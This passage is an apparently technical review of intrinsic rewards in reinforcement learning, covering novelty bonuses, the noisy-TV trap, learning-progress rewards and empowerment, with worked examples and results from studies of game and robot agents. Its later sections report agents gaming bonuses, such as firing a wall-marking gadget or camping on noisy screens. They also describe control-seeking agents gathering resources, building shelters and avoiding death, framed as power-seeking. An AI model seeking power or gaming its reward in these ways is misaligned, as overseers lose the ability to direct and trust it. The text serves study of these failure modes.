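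In other games the agents scored well by coincidence. In Bowling they beat agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI suspects the curious agents were drawn to the flashing of the scoreboard after a strike, which is hard to predict. In Super Mario Bros., new areas are unpredictable and lie in the direction the designers want players to go. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. The researchers suggest this happens when points have little to do with novelty, or when the agent explores inefficiently. In some games the agents seemed to minimise the score.

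In these experiments, the novelty bonus could shrink without losing influence on the policy, because the training procedure rescaled the advantages in every batch to the same spread. With no task reward in the mixture, small differences in novelty late in training affected the policy as much as large ones did early on. Rescaling similarly magnified differences of a thousandth of a point in the all-correct groups of the previous section.

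Novelty bonuses also make agents drop behaviour that scores well. Burda and colleagues ran RND in Montezuma's Revenge with no task reward, and the agents consistently found more than half the rooms. Under the best setting, four of five runs had a best return of 6,700, more than the average human score. The agents did not sustain this performance, because picking up a key earned a bonus only while it was new and opened the way to new rooms. Once it became repetitive, they had no reason to do it again.

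*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses curiosity in more complex games, on the premise that curiosity alone cannot clear them. Its agent gets more reward for screens that differ from everything in a buffer of earlier screens. Different training runs end in different policies, so the researchers sweep over many settings and collect any interesting play they find. The search regularly finds uses of a game's mechanics that their main game-playing agent has not learned or cannot perform consistently. Because the policies vary so much, knowing the bonus formula may not be enough to predict which activity a particular agent will end up with.

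### A bonus that starts again each episode

Fading novelty bonuses also hinder exploration. Once a room is familiar, the agent has no incentive to return to it, even if unexplored rooms lie beyond. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Never Give Up* by giving the agent a memory that empties at the start of every episode.

At each step, the agent converts the screen into features of the inverse-dynamics kind, compares them with the most similar ones in its memory, and then stores them. The bonus is

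r_episodic = 1/(√ΣK + c), where K = ε/(d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance between the current features and a stored set, d_m² is a running average that represents a typical squared distance, and ε and c are both 0.001. K equals 1 for a perfect match and about 0.001 at the typical distance, so the sum approximates the number of visits within the episode. If four stored screens match the current one exactly and the others are far away, the bonus is about 0.5.

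The agent multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor based on the RND error, which gives extra reward for things that are new over its whole lifetime. The factor can rise to 5 but cannot fall below 1, so the full episodic bonus remains after lifetime novelty has worn off. The agent can therefore earn this bonus again in each new episode by entering a room it has already visited thousands of times.

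A bonus like this always has some influence on the policy, and the designers note that they cannot easily switch it off after training. They therefore trained a single network to represent 32 policies with different bonus coefficients, from β = 0 to β = 0.3. To play for points, the agent uses the policy with β = 0. They compared this with an agent that had only one policy, with the bonus always on, and with R2D2 (Retrace), the agent on which they had built theirs:

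| Agent | Pong | Breakout | Beam Rider | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (Retrace), no novelty bonus | 20.9 | 838 | 111,100 | 415,600 |
| One policy, bonus always on | −9.4 | 864 | 114,600 | 684,700 |
| 32 policies, playing with β = 0 | 19.6 | 533 | 68,700 | 465,800 |

All four games give frequent points, so the agents did not need help finding them. The permanent bonus did no harm in three of the games. In Breakout, the agent scored 864, the maximum possible score. In Pong, where the best possible result is 21, it lost badly. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say only that the bonus may be completely misaligned with the goal of a game, and they do not describe how their agent lost. The long rallies of the earlier curious agents suggest one way this misalignment could arise.

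Adding a separate policy for points raised the score in Pong but lowered the scores in the other three games. The researchers suspect that features learned for novelty interfered with the policy for points, because all 32 policies shared a network. Setting the bonus to zero at the end does not undo its effects on training.

In Q*bert, as in many other games, the policies at the two extremes of the same network, β = 0 and β = 0.3, ended up playing equally well. In Pitfall! and Beam Rider, they behaved very differently. Whether a permanent drive for novelty visibly changes behavior may depend on whether pursuing novelty loses the agent points.

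Pitfall! may offer a weak test of the skull explanation. The single-policy agent averaged 15,200 points without the RND factor and 9,400 with it. One of the researchers' hypotheses is that RND encourages agents to keep interacting with danger, which is harmful in a game with hazards in every room. But the rooms look alike, which reduces the reward for finding new ones, and an on-screen timer makes old scenes look new. The scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be partly chance.

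An agent can give up some of an episodic bonus to earn task reward, even when the bonus never runs out. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked a lifetime bonus and an episodic bonus during training. The lifetime bonus dropped quickly and then kept declining. The episodic bonus rose as the agent learned to collect it, then fell when the task reward began to increase, although novelty was still available. A saturated task reward would remove this trade-off wherever the agent has time to spare.

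### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly measure how a novelty bonus affects success at a task, not how an agent uses the time left over. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) come closest to measuring this directly in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for 40 million frames in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors, and tracked the entropy of each policy.

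With simple descriptions of the grid as input, agents with a count bonus learned the tasks fastest. Their policy entropy dropped quickly as they approached the best policy, which Kayal and colleagues attribute to the shrinking bonus. Agents with an entropy bonus kept exploring unnecessarily, even in easy grids, and failed in some runs. Both results are what one would expect, since the count bonus fades and the entropy bonus does not. But a MiniGrid episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so the experiments don't show what successful agents would have done afterward.

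The results were different with images. The researchers reduced each image to a short binary code and counted the codes, but the codes often failed to capture what mattered. With most of the bonuses, entropy stayed high throughout training. These agents mostly failed to solve the tasks, so their continued wandering is evidence of a poor novelty signal, not of how agents behave after success.

Malegaonkar and colleagues measured how much a novelty bonus hurts performance when the task reward already guides agents well. In one version of their invisible-path task, agents received a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The researchers then added E3B, an episodic bonus given at every step based on how much the current observation differs from earlier ones. The success rate fell in four of the five agent designs with a memory, for example from 75 to 61 per cent in one and from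 31 to 18 per cent in another. It barely changed in the fifth.

NovelD, a bonus given less often, did less harm. An agent receives it only on the first visit to an observation in each episode, and only when the move leads somewhere sufficiently less familiar. NovelD made little difference to three of the five designs, slightly lowered success in one and raised it from 67 to 82 per cent in another. Both bonuses had the same coefficient, 0.03, so the timing of a bonus appears to matter as well as its nominal weight. However, none of these agents had mastered the task, and an agent with a perfect record might have been harder to distract.

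Researchers can reward language models for novelty among equally correct answers. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) scores the novelty of correct answers to mathematics problems. Adding this bonus directly to the reward of DAPO, the training method described earlier, made results worse. Using it to train separate explorer models worked better. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 45.6 per cent under DAPO to 48.9 per cent with an RND bonus. Running DAPO for four times as many steps gave 47.3 per cent, so extra training could account for part of the gain. Two other novelty measures, based on distances between the model's internal representations, gave 47.4 and 48.1 per cent.

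## Noise traps and the reward for learning progress

An agent can go on earning a prediction-error bonus from anything that stays unpredictable, such as television static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

### Why some errors never shrink

In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the information or capacity to represent the pattern, and a training procedure that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the first makes the error a useful sign of novelty, and it is the only one that more experience reliably removes. Statisticians call uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic and uncertainty from randomness aleatoric.

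Suppose an agent can either enter a room that always looks the same or press a button that switches a screen to one of eight equally likely channels. Its reward is its surprise in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability its model had assigned to what it saw. For both the room and the screen, the model counts how often each of eight possible outcomes has occurred and assigns an outcome seen N times in n tries the probability (N + 1)/(n + 8).

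The first visit to the room and the first press of the button both earn 3 bits. The second visit to the room earns 2.2 bits, the tenth 0.77 and the hundredth 0.10. Each press of the button still earns about 3 bits, because even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/8. Burda and colleagues note in their curiosity study that, in general, the expected reward with a perfect model equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy.

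The screen has no special attraction at the start. By the tenth visit it gives about four times as much reward as the room, and by the hundredth about 30 times as much. A noise trap therefore becomes stronger as the agent runs out of things to learn, so an agent that has mastered its surroundings is more vulnerable than a beginner.

In the earlier example of an agent one step from an exit, waiting was better than leaving whenever it earned more than 0.01 per step. With a bonus coefficient β of 0.01, the room is worth waiting in for six visits. The agent gets 0.03 per press from the screen, so it keeps pressing until the deadline.

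A model that is too weak can produce the same trap without any randomness. Suppose the button steps through the eight channels in a fixed order, but the model predicts the next channel without using the current one. Every channel then looks equally likely, and the agent earns 3 bits per press from a sequence that a better model would predict perfectly.

Noise attracts an agent to a particular place only if some places are noisier than others. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that when noise is equal everywhere, differences in a model's uncertainty still mainly reflect gaps in what it has learned. But equal noise can encourage an agent to delay ending its episode, as any constant bonus can.

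### Televisions, doorways and tagged walls

Burda and colleagues did not notice noise traps in their experiments on games, so they built one. Their maze had nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel.

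The television slowed learning drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. This suggests that once an agent has found the task reward, that reward can compete with the noise. An agent whose task reward is saturated can't earn more of it in its spare time, so the task reward no longer competes with the noise then.

Another trap appeared by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, Burda and colleagues used sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They compared their RND agent with an otherwise identical agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. By the end of training, the second agent was going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't know whether one more step would take it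 across. The whole screen changes at the crossing, so this small uncertainty probably caused a large prediction error.

The oscillating agent's mean score was 400, less than a sixth of the same algorithm's score without the bonus. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. But in Venture, the prediction-error bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712, so the harm depends on whether a game contains an easily reached source of unpredictability.

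Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found a trap that did not depend on chance. They trained agents to find goals in DMLab, a 3D maze simulator whose standard actions include firing a gadget that marks the walls. An agent with the ICM prediction-error bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this behaviour to procrastination. They note that the marks are predictable in theory, but that predicting them seems to require more knowledge of physics than the agent has.

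When the researchers removed the task reward, the ICM agent explored less than an agent with no bonus at all. It scored 72 on a measure of maze coverage, compared with 191 for the agent without a bonus. Taking away the gadget raised its score only to 87. After watching videos, the researchers suspected that the agent was now staying near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

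The ICM agent's coverage rose briefly early in training and then fell. Savinov and colleagues describe the agent as having exhausted its curiosity. Its behaviour may then have got worse because, as in the example of the room and the screen, the gadget provides much of the remaining error once the agent can predict ordinary movement through the maze.

### Rewarding what takes effort to reach

The remedy proposed by Savinov and colleagues rewards an agent for observations that are several steps away from anything it has seen in the current episode. They train a network on pairs of observations to judge whether an agent could get from one to the other within a few steps. At each step, the agent compares its current view with those in its memory. The bonus, before weighting, is

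r_int = 0.5 − C

Here C is close to 1 if the current view is within easy reach of something in memory and close to 0 otherwise. C is the 90th percentile of the comparisons instead of the maximum, so that a few mistaken judgements do not decide the result. The agent stores only views that earn a positive bonus, and the memory is emptied at the end of the episode.

Changing the channel earns the agent little under this rule because the new picture is only one step from the old one. Running in circles reduces its reward, since C is then high and the bonus negative. The constant also affects the agent's incentive to prolong or shorten an episode. The researchers found that 0.5 worked well when episodes had a fixed length, but preferred 1 when the length could vary. With 1, the bonus can never be negative, so the agent has no incentive to end an episode early to avoid a penalty.

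The reachability agent covered far more of the maze than the ICM agent, scoring 475 without a task reward. Another test added a television that filled the lower right quarter of the reachability agent's view. In some versions, an extra action switched the television to a random picture from a fixed set. In another, it showed new static at every step. The table gives the average task reward, with each goal worth 10 points. The "online" version keeps training the reachability network while the agent learns. The "position" agent gets a bonus for each new patch of floor it visits, based on the agent's true coordinates.

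| Agent | No television | 3 pictures | 30 pictures | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 27.0 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Reachability | 26.2 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 18.7 |
| Reachability, online | 41.6 | 24.3 | 18.5 | 28.2 |
| Position | 56.7 | 37.7 | 37.4 | 38.8 |

The reachability agents did better than ICM in every version but still lost many points. The agent with no bonus and the position agent also lost many points, though neither earned anything extra for watching television. Much of the loss must therefore have another cause, perhaps that a quarter of the view had become useless or misleading. Judging by the scores alone would overestimate how strongly the noise attracted the agents.

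A bonus that ignores noise can still distract an agent from a task it does well. In a room where agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones, the position agent scored 8.97, compared with 9.41 for the agent without a bonus. In videos, the position agent sometimes ran around excessively and missed good objects. The reachability agents did slightly better than the agent without a bonus in this room, but their bonus resets every episode, like the episodic bonus described earlier.

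### Rewarding improvement

An older remedy rewards the agent for getting better at prediction instead of for being wrong. Burda and colleagues trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner in 2007, among others. In its simplest form, learning progress is the old prediction error minus the new one:

r_int = error before learning − error after learning

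In the example, the first visit to the room lowers the expected surprise from 3 bits to 2.17, so the agent earns a reward of 0.83 bits. It earns 0.055 bits on the tenth visit and about 0.001 on the hundredth. The total reward from all visits cannot exceed 3 bits, because the expected surprise cannot fall below zero.

At the screen, the error starts and ends at 3 bits, so the total progress is zero. The counting model at first fits chance repetitions as if they were a pattern, so its average surprise rises to about 3.16 bits after a dozen presses before returning towards 3. An agent would receive small penalties at first and then small rewards that cancel them out.

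Schmidhuber's compression progress applies the same idea to the agent's whole history. Viteri and colleagues define it as the reduction in total description length when the agent updates its compressor, with both versions tested on the same history. Coding 800 visits to the room at 3 bits each takes 2,400 bits. If the updated compressor uses the fact that the view never changes, it needs almost no bits, so the compression progress is nearly 2,400 bits. No compressor can be expected to shorten the record of 800 random channels.

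Information gain instead measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version that an agent can calculate before it acts:

expected gain = H(next observation) − average H(next observation, given the rules)

H is entropy. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see next. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the environment's rules, averaged over all the rules it considers possible. The difference is the uncertainty it can still remove by learning.

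Suppose the agent starts out considering every possible set of eight probabilities equally likely, for both the screen and the room. Its predictions are then the same as those of the counting model, and its rewards change as follows:

| Reward in bits | Screen | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, first visit | 3 | 3 |
| Surprise, after 800 visits | 3 | 0.013 |
| Expected information gain, first visit | 0.52 | 0.52 |
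| Expected information gain, after 800 visits | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The screen yields some reward at first because the agent doesn't know that the eight channels are equally likely. After 800 presses, it has little left to learn about them. A common way to approximate this reward is to train several models and reward the agent for disagreement between them. At the screen, all the models eventually assign each channel a probability of about 1/8, so the disagreement disappears.

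These measures have required a lot of computation. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose one that requires less, called learning progress monitoring. They train a second network to estimate the error the previous version of the forward model would have made. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error, with both errors on a logarithmic scale. They use an average estimate of the old error because a comparison with a single old model can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

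They tested the reward on handwritten digits in a set-up much like the room and the screen. One starting image always led to an identical image, and another led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. The reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. A method that subtracts an estimate of the noise took about 400 steps to reach zero and gave different rewards for the two until then. A bonus based on distance from remembered observations kept giving higher rewards for the random images.

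The advantage carried over to agents that could move. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, the new method covered 1,434 when one wall displayed static, more than any rival method. Without noise, the distance-based bonus did slightly better. The new method's disadvantage without noise was clearer in a simple driving task, where the goal was to reach as many combinations of position and speed as possible. Agents rewarded for learning progress reached 77 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent for agents given a prediction-error bonus with inverse-dynamics features. When the researchers added an action that produced random observations, coverage fell to 67 and 13 per cent respectively.

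### When nothing is left to learn

Rewarding learning progress stops a random screen from holding an agent forever, but it doesn't determine what the agent does once it has little left to learn. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, information gain falls to zero as data accumulate. The value of each state then approaches its value under the task reward alone. If the task reward is saturated, the original tie returns, and the agent's behaviour again depends on the learning algorithm, including any entropy bonus and the noise in its updates.

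The tie may take a long time to return. For one family of smooth environments, the same paper derives a rate at which the gain shrinks:

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

Here n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of the model's input and α measures how smooth the environment's dynamics are. With α = 2, reducing the gain tenfold takes a thousand times as much data if d = 2 and a million times as much if d = 8. The rate assumes that the agent doesn't choose its observations cleverly, so an active learner might do better. Even so, an agent in a complicated environment could have something left to learn for as long as it runs.

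Small remaining differences can also determine what a perfect maximiser does with spare time. After 800 visits each, the expected gain is about a thousandth of a bit higher at the screen than in the room, so the maximiser would press the button until the screen's value fell below the room's, and then alternate between them. In a trained agent, errors in the estimated progress would probably be larger than this difference, and rescaling could magnify those errors.

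In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues saw the learning-progress reward decline as exploration levelled off, then rise sharply when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps. The learning-progress reward can't fully explain how the agent got there, since a reward near zero everywhere gives no direction. The task reward or chance may have helped.

If learning about one room makes an agent's network worse at predicting another, the agent could farm the reward for learning progress by going back and relearning what it had forgotten, without discovering anything new. Hou and colleagues did not test for this.

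### Maximum reward without the best information

An agent that perfectly maximises an intrinsic reward may still not find the most useful information. Viteri and colleagues show this with the alarm environment introduced earlier, where an agent that inspects the machine learns whether the alarm will ever ring but can no longer play with the random display. The alarm stays visible either way.

They compare two policies by asking whether the history collected under one could substitute for the history the other would have produced. An agent that inspected can simulate the display because it knows how the display works, but an agent that skipped inspection cannot reconstruct the missing answer. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, so in the worst case the agent that skipped inspection can only guess. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative.

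Several other standard rewards favour the display anyway, like the count-based bonus discussed earlier. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise whether the agent inspects or plays. After that, an active display produces another bit every second step, from a coin flip whose odds the agent already knows. For every discount factor below 1, the policies that maximise surprise are exactly those that skip inspection. The same policies maximise empowerment, the influence an agent's actions can have on its future, because the agent can control the digit on the display.

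Information gain does better, but it can fail if later learning counts as much as earlier learning. Viteri and colleagues assume a 50 per cent chance that the alarm never rings. If it does ring, the probability of it ringing at a given step halves with each step. The agent's initial uncertainty is then 2 bits. An agent that inspects receives 1 bit immediately and, on average, another from watching the alarm. An agent that plays receives both bits from the alarm, because a longer silence makes a future ring less likely. The undiscounted totals are equal, so this objective favours neither policy. Any discount or fixed deadline makes inspection better.

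The way a reward measures learning also matters. In another example, an agent can learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. A reward for information gain gives 4 bits for the complete answer and 3 for the partial one. But if the reward is the total change in the probabilities that the agent assigns to the 16 possible answers, learning everything at once gives 1.875, while the three separate steps give 1 each, for a total of 3. The agent then gets more reward for learning three bits than for learning all four, because it receives a separate reward each time it revises its beliefs.

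Compression progress can fail too. Viteri and colleagues construct a two-button example in which a policy can maximise compression progress and still miss information, at least when the designer fixes the compressor's language before choosing the possible worlds. The case for information gain is stronger when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, because the undiscounted total then always rises when a policy becomes strictly more informative. These proofs show what a reward encourages in a perfect maximiser, but a trained agent may behave differently.

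### Curiosity and control compared

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in agents that had no task reward during exploration. The agents moved through a grid containing lava, which ended the episode, and ice, on which they slipped at random. Some agents were tabular and received simple, fixed descriptions of their position and direction. Others used Dreamer, which learns a model of the world from images.

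Among the tabular agents, those seeking information gain explored the most, but they often slid into lava while collecting data on the ice. Agents seeking empowerment stayed where they started and never died. Agents rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and discovered more places per death.

The researchers also tested Dreamer agents on grids in which walls moved at random. The agents kept watching the walls and rarely reached the goal squares, although information gain should in theory stop rewarding such movements once the agent understands them. This is probably because the researchers measured how far the agent's estimate of the current state moved when it saw the new image, instead of how much it learned about the rules. By this measure, an agent whose internal states perfectly represented the eight channels of the random screen would get 3 bits for every press, however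 long it had watched, so a reward called information gain can still leave an agent with a noisy-TV problem.

Dreamer agents rewarded for novelty showed the least varied behaviour of all. Their internal model kept changing its description of familiar scenes as it trained, so old places counted as new and the agents could earn a novelty bonus while moving back and forth among a few states.

After this exploration phase, the researchers tested the Dreamer agents in new layouts with only a task reward. Agents that had sought novelty or information did best in predictable grids, and those that had sought empowerment did better in random ones. In predictable grids, the empowerment agents settled in open areas away from walls and lava, which the researchers call a comfort zone. Where obstacles moved at random, staying still could reduce their control, and they roamed continuously.

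## Empowerment and keeping options open

An agent that can get no more reward from its task could use the remaining time to reach a state from which it can do many other things. Empowerment is an intrinsic reward for being in such a state. It measures, in bits, how much the agent's choice of actions can determine what it observes later. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) that the aim was to unify drives as different as accumulating money, leading a gang and staying healthy, all of which give an individual more control over its surroundings.

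### Counting the places an agent can reach

The definition treats the environment as a communication channel. A sequence of actions goes in at one end, and a later state comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the actions can carry into the later state:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, S′ is the state where it ends, and H is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about S′ for someone who doesn't know which actions the agent chose, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who does. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose A.

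In a deterministic environment the second term is zero, because the actions fix the outcome. The first term is largest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each state it can reach. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. From an open cell, it can reach five cells in one step, including its own, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach only three, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell, so the agent can reach only 13 cells from an open cell (3.70 bits) and six from a corner (2.58 bits).

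The horizon, which is the number of steps ahead, affects where the agent goes. In an empty room of 11 by 11 cells, the values are:

| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from the centre | Cells reachable from a corner | Cells that tie for the highest empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (2.32 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) | 81 |
| 2 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) | 49 |
| 5 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 21 (4.39 bits) | 1 |
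| 10 | 121 (6.92 bits) | 66 (6.04 bits) | 1 |
| 20 | 121 (6.92 bits) | 121 (6.92 bits) | 121 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent has a reason to leave the wall but no reason to go any farther. With a horizon of five, the centre is the single best cell. With a horizon of 20, the agent can reach every cell from anywhere, so all cells are equally good.

Empowerment measured over a short horizon can also be zero even when the agent fully controls a later outcome. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice and then sees whether its two choices differed. The first choice has no visible effect one step later, so one-step empowerment at the start is zero. Two-step empowerment is one bit, because the agent's two choices fully determine the result.

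Noise reduces empowerment by raising the second term. If the floor is icy and a random one of the five actions replaces the agent's choice half the time, an open cell has a one-step empowerment of only 0.55 bits. A corner without ice has nearly three times as much. For the same reason, a button that switches a screen to one of eight channels at random gives no empowerment, although each press produces 3 bits of surprise. A remote control with a separate button for each channel gives 3 bits of empowerment.

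The agent doesn't have to use any of these options, so it can have 3.70 bits of empowerment while standing still. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, and that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are not the ones it uses to act.

### A reward that does not wear off

Empowerment depends only on the current state and on how the environment works, whereas a novelty bonus depends on the agent's past. An open cell therefore has an empowerment of 2.32 bits however often the agent has visited it. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a complement to drives for learning, because it still gives an agent a reason to act when there is nothing new to learn.

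In the earlier example of an agent one step from an exit, a count bonus made waiting worthwhile for only the first 99 visits. If the agent instead receives one-step empowerment in an open cell, any coefficient above 0.0043 raises the reward above the threshold of 0.01 per step, and the agent waits until the deadline in every episode, no matter how long it trains.

Learning can also increase the empowerment reward. An agent that doesn't know where it is on the grid can't tell where a move will take it, so it estimates that it has less control. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, argue that building a better causal model is the most effective way to gain empowerment. But an agent that only moves towards states where it estimates its empowerment is higher may never build that model. Salge and colleagues point out that a place the agent has barely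 explored can look noisy, because its actions there seem to have unpredictable results. The agent would then avoid a place where it might have learned to exert a lot of control.

An agent can stop moving even when its reward never runs out. In the room of 11 by 11 cells, an agent with a five-step horizon walks to the centre and has no reason to leave. This pattern fits Mantiuk and colleagues' empowerment agents, which settled in comfort zones when their surroundings were predictable.

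### Stairs, bridges and islands

The first empowerment agents moved around in mazes, where they could change only their own position. Salge and colleagues put their agents in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. Each agent had a perfect model of this world and no task. It could move in four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of six neighbouring places, destroy the block it carried, or do nothing.

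With 12 actions, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, so the agent tried only 1,000 random sequences in its model for each possible next action. It counted the different places where these ended up and took the action with the highest count. This method tends to miss places that few sequences reach. If one random sequence in a thousand leads to a place, 1,000 samples will miss it 37 per cent of the time. The estimate is therefore biased towards places with many routes to them, and it varies by chance from one step to the next.

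Agents with different bodies changed the world in different ways. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up blocks from the ground and built a staircase to the upper levels with them. A flying agent removed blocks in its way, mostly from the central column. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole, but part of its empowerment still came from places it could reach only by digging down.

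Like a task reward, empowerment can reach a ceiling. In the run the researchers plotted for the climbing agent, estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, and the agent then mostly stayed at the top of its stairs.

In another world, a stream of lava, deadly to touch or stand beside, separated the agent from a larger area. The agent usually picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It chose each action by comparing only the states one action away, rather than planning the whole sequence. Holding a block increased the number of places it could reach within 15 steps, and so did placing the block over the lava. After crossing, the agents' behaviour varied much more, probably because no further change offered such a large gain.

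When lava spread across the whole surface, the agents most often put down a block and stood on it, and sometimes did nothing after that. Others dug a cave, sealed the top and tunnelled, and some stopped the flow with dams and trenches. No agent died in about 50 trials. The reward had no term for death, but a dead agent can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero.

These results depend on favorable conditions. The agents knew exactly how the lava would spread, the world had no randomness, and the count included only the agent's own location. Stairs and bridges are obviously useful to an agent that counts the places it can reach, because they increase that count.

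### Estimating control with learned skills

Counting end points doesn't work in a large environment that the agent has to learn about by acting. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces counting with an algorithm that trains two policies together. One learns skills, and their variety provides an estimate of empowerment. The other learns to reach states where the estimate is high.

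A skill here is a way of behaving that the agent selects with a random code z. While the agent carries out the skill, a classifier tries to work out the code from the state where the skill began and a later state. The skill policy's reward is in essence

r = log₂ [ q(z | start, later state) / p(z) ]

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct code and p is the probability of the code before anyone sees the result. With eight equally likely skills, a classifier that is certain and right gives a reward of 3 bits, and one that can only guess gives zero. The policy earns more by making its skills lead to recognisably different places. The actual algorithm uses a continuous range of codes, but the principle is the same.

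This reward, averaged over the course of the skills, is a lower bound on the starting state's empowerment. Ji and colleagues use "effective empowerment" for the control that a given set of skills achieves, and "potential empowerment" for the most that any set could achieve. The second policy's reward for each state is the state's estimated empowerment, averaged over eight random skills. In each episode, this policy acts for the first 100 steps, and then the agent carries out one random skill from the state it has reached. Without this switch, the agent learned skills only at its usual starting point, and the second policy did not reliably find states with high empowerment.

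The researchers tried the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot in a closed arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables describing the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, then used its skills to move in different directions. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In a third test, a robotic gripper moved behind three blocks, stayed near them, and used its skills to knock them around. Agents trained with two older methods of estimating empowerment barely moved in the first test and did not consistently approach the ball in the second.

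The hardest test was Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights off monsters. Without any task reward, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agents driven by intrinsic exploration rewards with the same amount of training. The agents collected wood and saplings, built crafting tables, made tools, and learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, one agent learned to surround itself with plants and tables when enemies appeared at night, which the researchers describe as building a house.

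### How much of the power-seeking emerged

Ji and colleagues describe gathering resources, building defences and staying alive as emergent behaviours, and people often call such behaviours power-seeking. But the reward was for control, so the search for control did not emerge from anything else. Whether agents also seek power under ordinary task rewards is a separate question that theorems address. The Crafter results can show which behaviours follow from a reward for control, though these depend heavily on the designers' choices.

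In Crafter, empowerment covered only the agent's inventory. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with much control over its health might learn skills for lowering it. Counting the inventory makes gathering materials valuable almost by definition, since an agent with wood can produce more different inventories than an agent with nothing. The choice of what to count also affected the robot's behavior in the two tests with the ball. The robot and the arena were the same in both, but the robot sought out the ball only when the designers counted the ball alone.

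Survival is better evidence of emergence, because the inventory contains no information about monsters. The agents avoided death because it would end their control over the inventory. Agents rewarded only for each step they stayed alive also learned to survive, but they did not learn the more complex crafting that the control-seeking agents did.

The shelters are harder to interpret. The skill policy earns reward for changing the inventory, and placing a plant or a table does this by using up materials, so some of the building may be a by-product of that reward. The illustrated house came from early in one training run. The other four runs also produced structures, but Ji and colleagues show selected episodes and do not report how often agents built anything or whether the structures protected them.

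The achievement count is also a loose measure of empowerment seeking because it covers the whole episode. The empowerment-seeking policy controls only the first 100 steps, and a random skill controls up to 900 more. Training also began with a simplified skill reward that encouraged exploration, then gradually switched to one that estimates empowerment. Agents trained only on the simplified reward unlocked more than nine achievements, though the result no longer estimated empowerment. They unlocked far fewer when trained on the empowerment estimate from the start. Much of the progress in the game therefore seems to come from learning varied skills, whether or not the agent also seeks states with high empowerment.

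### Control over nothing in particular

Empowerment measures how much an agent can control, whether or not those things matter. Belikov argues that an agent could therefore get stuck beside a switch with many settings, much as a curious agent gets stuck in front of a random screen. He calls this "camping on a toy". His cases are arguments, not experiments, but the mathematics supports them.

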